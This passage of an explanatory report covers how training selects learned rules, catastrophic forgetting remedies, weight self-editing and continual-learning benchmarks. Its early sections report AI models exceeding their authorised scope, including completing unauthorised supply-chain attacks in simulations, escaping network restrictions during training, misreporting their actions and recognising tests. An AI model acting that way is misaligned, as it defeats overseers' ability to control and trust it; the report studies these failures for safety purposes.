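Better generalisation would therefore help us control AI systems only if training selects the intended rule, and it would not by itself make that selection more likely. The CoinRun agent already had excellent general skills, and the remedy was to train it on more informative levels.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to tell which rule a frontier model has learned. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to changes in Astra's training, including the mix of pretraining data and the grading of its attempts in reinforcement learning.

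The same two models ranked the other way round in AISI's simulations. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra continued even though its instructions put anything not listed out of bounds. Sometimes it concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

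The percentages are not directly comparable. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skilled model would score higher even if it were no more willing to attack. AISI also tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, Astra's restraint in OpenAI's test did not extend to all of AISI's scenarios. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

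### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to disclose its actions accurately.

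The model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Rewards for overcoming technical obstacles may also have taught the model to treat a missing permission as an obstacle. That would be goal misgeneralisation if the graders had rewarded only authorised work, and a flawed reward if they had also rewarded unauthorised work. OpenAI said at the time that it would investigate the cause, but it has not published evidence for either explanation.

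In a separate incident on 20 September, another OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Its predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests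 become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. The greater awareness makes the scores harder to interpret, but it does not show that the model behaves worse outside tests.

OpenAI detected the regression and shelved the release, which is a partial success for control. The case is less encouraging for prediction, because OpenAI found the regression by testing the model after training it.

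### Predicting which rule training selects

AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* aims to make such predictions possible before or during training. It starts from the problem of underspecification. AISI wants to know which choices of network design, learning algorithm and data favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. It also wants to map the distinct outcomes that training can reach and find measurements that would show which one a run is approaching, so that developers could intervene before the run ends.

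One candidate measurement is the local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It describes how much the weights can vary around a solution without making the fit noticeably worse. Suppose a network has a single weight w, whose best value is zero. If moving w away from zero adds w² to the loss, all values within 0.01 of zero keep the extra loss below 0.0001. If it adds w⁴, all values within 0.1 of zero do, a range ten times as wide. The coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. When solutions fit the data equally well, the theory predicts that learning will favour the one with the lower coefficient. If running to the right had a lower coefficient than seeking the coin, researchers might be able to foresee the CoinRun agent's mistake without moving the coin. But the theory describes an idealised learner, and AISI acknowledges a significant gap between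 theoretical models and the way developers train networks.

AISI observes that most current explanations of failures in unfamiliar situations are constructed after the fact, and asks for theories that could have predicted the failures. Li and colleagues' distance measure is a modest step towards such theories, because it uses the original model's representations, which researchers can examine before any fine-tuning. It predicts where a known flaw will spread, but not whether training will produce one. AISI also asks how quickly models forget safety constraints when developers continue to fine-tune them, and whether theory can set an upper limit on the rate. It knew of no earlier work on that question.

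## Why neural networks forget, and methods that reduce it

A neural network that trains on something new can abruptly lose abilities it had before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AISI's question about how quickly fine-tuning erases safety constraints concerns one case of it. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer. It is one reason developers freeze a model's weights before release instead of letting the model learn from its users.

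### How a new task overwrites an old one

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, but each training step adjusts them using only the examples in the current batch, without measuring any damage to other abilities.

Let L_A be the loss on an old task and L_B the loss on a new one. Each loss has a gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss changes as each weight increases. Call these gradients g_A and g_B. A training step on the new task changes the weights w to w − η × g_B, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the old loss becomes approximately

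L_A − η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on the new task also lowers the old task's loss. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises.

Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On the old task, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. On the new task, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 0. The loss is half the squared error. Training on the old task has brought the weights to (0.8, 0), where the old loss is 0.02 and the new loss is 0.32. At these weights, the gradients of the old and new losses are (−0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.8), and their dot product is −0.16.

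One step of size 0.1 on the new task moves the weights to (0.72, −0.08). The new loss falls to 0.205 and the old loss rises to 0.039, close to the formula's prediction of 0.036. If training continues on the new task alone, the weights settle at (0.4, −0.4), where the new loss is zero but the old loss is 0.18, nine times its value before the first step.

The network could have performed both tasks, because the weights (1, −1) solve both perfectly. Ordinary training instead moved the weights to the nearest solution of the new task, which did not solve the old one.

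### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight network, training on both tasks together leads to the weights (1, −1). AI companies use a version of replay when they mix old material with new, as Transformer describes.

Replay requires someone to keep the old data and train on it again. A network that learns 100 tasks of equal size, one after another, and replays every earlier task in full each time does 5,050 tasks' worth of training instead of 100. Replaying a small sample of the old data takes much less computation, but it protects only the abilities the sample covers. A developer who replays mathematics and code may not notice that the model is getting worse at Welsh. People who fine-tune someone else's model often don't have its original training data.

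### Protecting important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that doesn't need the old data during new training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most to the old task. Training minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (w_i − w*_i)²

where w*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i is the weight's importance, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's outputs on the old task with respect to that weight. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important ones.

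In the two-weight network, the old task never uses w₂, so w₁ has importance 1 and w₂ has importance 0. EWC therefore holds w₁ in place and solves the new task by changing only w₂. An equal penalty on both weights gives a poor compromise between the two tasks.

| Training method (λ = 1 for the penalties) | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | (0.8, 0) | 0.02 | 0.32 |
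| New task only | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | (0.53, −0.27) | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| EWC | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Replay of the old task | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same result in a larger network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally stopped it from learning later tasks properly. With EWC, it could learn the later tasks and still remember the earlier ones.

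They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games in random order. Agents could earn up to 1 point per game, with human-level play earning the full point. Agents without EWC never reached a total of 1 point across the ten games, while those with it learned several games. The EWC agents had other aids, including separate memories of recent play for each game and a few game-specific weights, so the EWC penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

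EWC stores an importance and an old value for every weight, or 54 billion extra numbers for a model with 27 billion weights. Its penalty also treats each weight separately. If an old task depends on w₁ + w₂, increasing both weights by 1 raises the squared-error loss by 2 but the penalty by only 1. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) adds that Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty for only two tasks, and that its use for longer sequences is open to question.

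Long task sequences also reveal the stability–plasticity trade-off. Stability is how well a network keeps what it has learned, and plasticity is how well it can learn something new. A network with fixed weights is perfectly stable but cannot learn anything. Under EWC, each new task makes more weights resistant to change, which leaves fewer free for the next task.

### When a network stops learning

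A network can also lose plasticity when nothing protects its old knowledge. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers tested the network only on the pair it had just studied, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score. By the 2,000th task, networks that had got up to 88% right on early tasks did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

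In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on five classes of pictures, then added five more at a time until there were 100. They kept training on the old classes, again so that forgetting would not affect the result. Training in stages left the final network 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

Reinforcement learning produced a more severe failure. A simulated robot ant improved at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse, although nothing in its environment had changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every trial.

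Dohare and colleagues found that the weights in these networks kept growing while many units became inactive. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the slope for its incoming weights is also zero, so backpropagation cannot make the unit active again.

One remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a single operation to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At each step it resets a tiny fraction of the units, choosing the least useful. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so they have no immediate effect on the network's output. Reset units are exempt from further resets for a while so that they have time to become useful. In a layer of 1,000 units, a reset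 rate of one in 10,000 per step replaces one unit every ten steps.

This method takes little computation and kept the networks learning in all of these experiments. But it treats lost plasticity and might make forgetting worse, because an old task may need a unit that has been idle lately. In the ant experiments, its performance also depended heavily on its settings unless the researchers added a mild penalty on large weights.

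Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning requires a random component that gradient descent lacks. Their results make this less clear-cut, because a penalty on large weights kept the image classifiers improving over at least 5,000 tasks without random resets. The penalty alone worked less well in the ant experiments, where it kept the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. They did not test large language models, where such a systematic study would have been far too expensive.

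### Changing less of a language model

Developers often fine-tune a language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A rank-8 addition to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. But the addition affects the output for almost every input, so training few numbers doesn't prevent interference.

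*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) describes a method that updates only the parts of a network that the new information uses. The model has memory layers, which are large tables of trainable slots, and each token activates only a few of them. Fine-tuning changes only the slots that the new text activates often and ordinary pretraining text activates rarely. After the model had learned a set of new facts this way, its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA and by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, although all three methods taught the new facts equally well. The method requires a model with memory layers, and isolated facts are easier to assign to separate slots than skills that draw on the whole network.

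### Staying close to what the model already does

Forgetting also depends on where a model's training answers come from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts, with supervised fine-tuning, where it imitates answers from another source. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better.

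They traced the difference to how far training moved the model's answers on the new task, which they measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, an equally good but differently worded one 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning could remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio between the two good ones, which would then have probabilities of 80% and 20%. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is

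0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69

If the model instead learns to imitate an expert who always gives the second answer, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both models are always right, but the one that imitates the expert has changed much more.

In a small experiment with image classifiers, divergence from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose its training answers to minimise this divergence. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from keeping the model close to the original.

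Reinforcement learning still needs a reward and at least some successful attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question together with an expert's worked answer, while the student receives only the question and generates its own answer. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The model therefore learns from the expert's answer while training on text it generated itself.

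This method taught new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting. A single model also learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones, which is much closer to continual learning than improving on one task. The method suits stronger models because the teacher is only as good as the model's in-context learning, and generating fresh answers adds compute to training.

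### Learning at several speeds

Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, divides a network into blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every few tokens and another only after thousands, so the fast block can take in recent information without immediately disturbing the slow one. Nested Learning compares this to human memory, in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the neocortex changes gradually. Google tested Hope, a design based on this idea, with up to 1.3 billion weights, and it did better on language tasks than a standard Transformer of similar size. It is unknown whether the advantage would hold in a model of frontier size or over months of use.

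Hope builds on Titans, an earlier Google design with a small memory module whose weights change as the model processes text. These weights change more when the text is more surprising, while the main network stays fixed. This is a form of test-time training.

The test-time training that did well on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 used a temporary LoRA addition for each puzzle. The program trained it on practice problems made from the puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating the grids. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) found that this made a model up to six times as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning did. The program discards the addition after each puzzle, which prevents forgetting but also means that nothing the model learns from one puzzle carries over to the next.

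### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model choose what to train on. In their system, SEAL, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which can restate the information in a more useful form and specify training settings. Ordinary fine-tuning then applies the self-edit. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the best performance after fine-tuning.

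In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on its own notes (self-edits), slightly more than after training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for several passages one after another, performance on the earlier passages declined. Although SEAL improves the training data, the weight updates can still overwrite old knowledge. SEAL also requires a lot of computation, because scoring each candidate self-edit takes a separate round of fine-tuning and testing.

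### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that language models could improve a network by writing new values into its weights, without using gradients. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, or roughly 130,000 numbers, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

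Astra traced the small model's failures to a single direction in two of its layers. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern in that list. If the output is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), removing the direction leaves (0, 4). Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* that this edit mainly stopped the model from looping until it ran out of room to answer. Astra had limited success with a model that lacked such an obvious fault.

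Hu and colleagues repeated the approach in 16 editing runs, again with Astra as the editor. Three attempts on the same small model raised its MATH-500 score by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 percentage points. The best attempt changed only 1,023 numbers, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. A model with 9 billion weights already scored 97.7%, and Astra found no edit that improved it. In six of the 16 runs, Astra kept the original weights.

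In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-weight Qwen model edit its own weights, using its graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Versions with 4 and 9 billion weights made random changes that broke them, and a 2-billion-weight version made no edit.

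The 6.6-point edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers reached the length limit afterwards. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. In another session, the model wrote in its diagnosis that 96% of the answers it completed were correct. Both this edit and Astra's therefore seem to have helped a model use mathematics it already knew, which is valuable but different from learning something new.

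A model can also make useful edits to its own weights without much understanding of them. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself, and in the best case its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 11.8% to 62.2%. The model mostly changed whichever weights came first in the list it saw, and it explained one edit with "The cost of one chair is $11." In a comparison on GSM8K with equal budgets, random edits reached 32.8% and the model's own edits reached 31.9%. On MATH-500, the model's edits reached 17.3%, while random search with the same budget found no improvement.

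A simpler program may also do the editor's job. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) replaced the language model with a fixed procedure that looks for outlying weights and unwanted directions. This procedure chose the right kind of repair in 83.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a 27-billion-weight language model using the same tools. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) finds that completed edits by frontier models roughly match ordinary fine-tuning, and concludes that the technique "adds legibility, not accuracy". People can read the program behind an edit, but they can't read millions of small gradient steps in the same way.

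### From one edit to continual learning

Fan and colleagues' model did not learn continually, because each of its eight sessions began with the original weights and nothing carried over between them. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The accuracy of the model in use rose with each submission, which Fan and colleagues emphasise, but three unrelated gains would come in ascending order one time in six by chance.

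The gains from separate sessions can't be added either. The two edits that clearly helped raised accuracy by 4.0 and 6.6 points, and both reduced the number of unfinished answers. If they fixed many of the same answers, applying both would raise accuracy by much less than 10.6 points, and might lower it.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) let edits accumulate over five rounds. In each round, a model with 27 billion weights proposed eight edits to itself. The researchers merged the best edit if it raised the score on 500 hidden problems, and the edited model then proposed the next eight. The score rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points in the first four rounds and not at all in the fifth. The 0.1-point gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000, since the model answered each problem four times. Picking the best of eight noisy scores also exaggerates the gains. On a separate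 test, the score rose by 1.45 points in total, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

This is modest evidence that edits can build on one another, but every round involved practice on the same kind of mathematics, and Zhang and Li did not measure whether other abilities got worse. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full problem. It reports that a second edit added a new ability to a network while preserving the one added by the first.

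*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tests 10,000 edits in a row, using older methods that change individual facts in a language model. Methods that ignored earlier edits made the weights grow without limit, and the model's general understanding of language deteriorated within a few hundred edits. One method that took account of earlier edits failed at around 6,000. Methods designed to give the same result as making all the edits at once kept the model stable for all 10,000. Two edits, or five rounds of self-editing, are too few to reveal damage that builds up this slowly.

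## Learning on the job: measurements and consequences for safety testing

Developers can keep an AI agent's weights fixed to avoid the damage that repeated changes cause. The agent can still learn on the job from a long record of its work in its input, or from notes it has saved. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can learn as much this way as an employee does in the first months of a job. Learning on the job also matters for safety testing, because an agent that has learned in any of these ways is no longer quite the system its developer tested.

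### Must the weights change?

Dwarkesh Patel sets out both positions in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The case for fixed weights starts from the common remark that new employees take six months or more to become useful. If a model could hold six months of work in its input and learn from it there, nobody would need to move those lessons into the weights. Engineers have already made inputs much longer, and supporters expect a few more years of progress to remove the remaining limits.

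According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an agent that records its work as screenshots fills 1 million tokens in about half an hour. Ten million tokens hold around six hours, and 10 billion hold eight months of round-the-clock use. At that rate, six months of office work at 40 hours a week would take about 1.7 billion tokens. Epoch AI also gives a more hopeful estimate that 40 million tokens might hold several months of work, if text and audio alone can capture it.

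Long inputs also need a lot of memory. A Transformer keeps a KV cache of intermediate numbers for every token it has read, and uses it whenever it writes a new token. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, a single agent needs 4 terabytes for 40 million tokens and 170 terabytes for 1.7 billion. Patel argues that a model can't keep enlarging this cache as it learns from more and more users.

Patel's deeper argument is that people condense their experience as they learn, which helps them generalise. He compares a model, which holds its input almost word for word, to the rare people who can recite random tables of numbers years after seeing them. He also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that performance can degrade when a model handles longer inputs than it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones,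 though he grants that he may be reading too much into the remark.

By Patel's estimate, AI companies use 30 to 50% of their computation to run models for customers, and none of that work improves the model. This is wasteful because customers give the model real assignments, on which it makes the mistakes it most needs to learn from.

Patel is just as sceptical of written notes. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, fails, and writes down what went wrong. Another beginner then reads the notes and tries to play. Jessy Lin, the first author of the study on sparse memory fine-tuning, takes a similar view in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. She thinks a poor grasp of new and changing contexts now limits models more than a lack of raw intelligence does, and she wants to train those contexts into the weights. Her company, Engram, works on this problem,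 so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

The saxophone example is convincing for a skill the learner lacks altogether, but less so for office work, where many of the lessons are facts, such as who has to approve an invoice. A language model that reads notes about a company's software can also already program, unlike the second student, who can't play.

Part of the dispute is about what "continual learner" means. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) doesn't apply the term to a frozen model reasoning over a temporary input, but accepts that an agent built around such a model can carry lessons between attempts in an external memory. Researchers can measure how well such an agent learns.

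### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether agents improve with experience. Their benchmark, published in June 2026, has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems:

- Software: the agent fixes 19 bugs in two open-source projects, in as few steps as possible.
- Radio monitoring: it maps the transmitters on a band from 90 scans, although some transmitters fall silent for long periods.
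- Epidemiology: it estimates survival from an invented disease, using 20 data sets from five studies that name and code their variables differently.
- Databases: it answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure column names.
- Poker: it plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits that it can exploit.
- Sales: it makes 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer, seeing one store's recent figures at a time.

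The problems in each task share a hidden structure, such as the layout of the code or an opponent's habits. The agent isn't told what this structure is and can't have learned it in pretraining. Two or three experts reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that an agent could learn from the earlier problems.

In the database task, for example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods, and an agent that has found this out doesn't need to check again. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns 1 minus the share of that budget the agent used. A correct answer therefore earns 0.80 after three queries and 0.93 after one. After question 20, the researchers add a column of updated prices for electronics and leave the old column in place, so an agent relying on its earlier knowledge gets an outdated price and no error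 message.

A high score doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the first problem. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system in two ways. The stateful version keeps its experience from one problem to the next, and the stateless version starts each problem afresh. They then calculated

normalised gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

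If a system averages 0.40 without its experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, meaning that experience closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Dividing by that gap makes the comparison fairer to strong systems, since one that starts at 0.90 can't improve by more than 0.10.

The researchers averaged nearly all stateful results over five runs per task. They also calculated a normalised reward, which measures every system relative to the stateless score of GPT-5.4. The table gives results for the two models they tested with the most kinds of memory.

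| Model | What carries over between problems | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost per full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | full history in the input | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | history, condensed when long (Claude Code) | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | notepad the model writes itself | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | full history in the input | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
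| GPT-5.4 | extracted memories, ten retrieved per step (Mem0) | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | playbook revised after each problem (ACE) | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | notepad the model writes itself | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain of the 12 systems, at 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the input works better than software built to manage memory. This holds for reward, but on gain Mem0 and the full history were level for GPT-5.4, with margins of error of 6 and 9 points.

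A system can also show a large gain because it started out very badly. On the epidemiology task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system but the lowest reward, because its stateless version had done far worse than someone who simply reported each study's average. At poker, Sonnet did worse with the notepad, winning only 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands when it kept notes, compared with about 317 when it treated each hand separately.

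The results behind these averages also varied widely between tasks. In radio monitoring, the frequencies GPT-5.4 reported had an average overlap of 0.51 with those actually in use when it had its full history, compared with 0.22 without it. Sales forecasts also improved greatly. Gains on the software task were mostly small, and on the epidemiology task most agents stayed close to zero, although the experts had judged its structure learnable. Agents received no scores between problems on that task, so they had to notice their own mistakes.

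A gain of 25.4% is better than it sounds, because even a perfect learner couldn't reach 100%. Reaching the maximum on the database task would require answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about an unknown database. Nobody yet knows what people would score. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, says on its *Continual Learning Bench* website that human tests are still in preparation. Until those results exist, the benchmark shows that agents don't collect all the rewards, but it can't show that they learn worse than people.

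It also doesn't cover the newest models. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, none using a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, which was released in April. Some of the leaderboard's figures differ from those in the paper. Sonnet 4.6 has a gain of 24.1% with either its full history or Claude Code, and for GPT-5.4, Mem0 now leads the full history by 22.4% to 18.9%. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 is 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper. The ranking of the memory systems is therefore much less certain than the finding that all of them leave room for improvement.

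### How the agents failed

Some agents overreacted to the latest result. In one sales run, an agent that had scored 0.945 concluded it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, and cut its forecast to about 228 beds a year for the next five years. Its next score was 0.936, and it concluded it had now predicted too few. Although it had seen years of sales by then, it gave more weight to that one round's feedback and raised its forecast to 321 beds in the first year, rising to 580.

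Other agents had useful notes but didn't apply them. By the fifteenth data set in the epidemiology task, one agent had seen three earlier studies that measured variables such as family history and memory scores. The new study lacked those variables, so the agent needed to use what it had already learned. But it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to some other study, gave all 28 the same survival figures, and earned almost nothing. Asawa and colleagues also saw agents keep wrong early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

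To separate these weaknesses, the researchers split each system's gain in two. The stability part comes from the first problem after the task changes, when the agent has only older knowledge to use. The plasticity part comes from later problems, once the agent has some experience of the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability gain. It adapted to each set of conditions but carried little over to the next. Sonnet with its notepad had the most stability but adapted more slowly. The stability–plasticity trade-off therefore appears even when the weights never change.

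### What experience improves

Other tests give a more favourable picture of memory. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models over 346 rounds of work, using two harnesses and several kinds of memory. Every model did better with each kind of memory than with none. Adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had its own gave less consistent results, lowering the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

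How much memory appears to help an agent depends on how the tasks are related. An agent that has written a date parser can reuse it in a calendar but not in a music player. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by building sequences in which later tasks reuse what an agent can learn from earlier ones. It compares memory designs on these sequences and on ordinary ones, in coding, research and language tasks. The ordinary sequences barely distinguished the designs, while the controlled ones showed more clearly which designs took in new knowledge. Outside the controlled sequences, memory often produced only small gains and sometimes made the agents worse.

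*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested five agents on short series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. Each agent did every series twice, once in a continuous session with its old files and conversation available, and once with a complete reset before each problem. The model, data and time limit were the same in both runs.

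The main measure was an agent's best score so far, averaged over the whole time limit, so it is higher when the agent finds good solutions sooner. If an agent finds a solution worth 0.8 after 6 of its 30 minutes, the measure is 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64. If it takes 18 minutes to find the same solution, the measure is 0.32, even though its final best score is the same.

| Agent | Gain in speed (points out of 100) | Gain in final result |
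|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents were faster with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. Its median gain was just 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for much of its average gain. The continuous sessions led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 at the end. Qin and colleagues found that experience helped the agents reach a first working solution sooner, or start from a better one. When the researchers discounted both advantages, experience no longer put any agent ahead.

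The strongest models had the least to gain, because they already did well after a reset. Time limits of 30 minutes and series of three to five problems also give agents little chance to build up experience. On the artificial data sets, four of the five agents benefited more on every later problem than on the first, so longer series might show a larger benefit.

A continuous session carries over old code and working habits as well as lessons. To isolate the lessons in one series of energy forecasts, Qin and colleagues had agents write short cards about what they had learned and passed on only the cards. Some agents got cards from earlier problems in the series, some got cards from an unrelated series, and others got none. Relevant cards changed where the agents started and how they searched, but didn't reliably improve their final results. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards helped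 the final result about as much as relevant ones, so the improvement probably didn't come from the lessons. In one case, a very specific card kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model.

On balance, agents with fixed weights can carry facts and code forward, which saves them time. There is much less evidence that they become better at the work, which Patel says notes can't achieve. The benchmarks by Asawa, Shu and Qin don't settle whether he is right, because none tested a method that updates the weights. A fair test would run agents with fixed weights and agents with updating weights on the same job for months. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) say in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most reported improvements to agents come from a single round of optimisation against a fixed benchmark, which doesn't show whether the gains last or accumulate in use.

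### Agents whose safety declined with experience

An agent's behaviour can change after release along with its skills. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that alter themselves in four ways: by retraining their weights, storing memories, collecting tools, and reorganising how they work.

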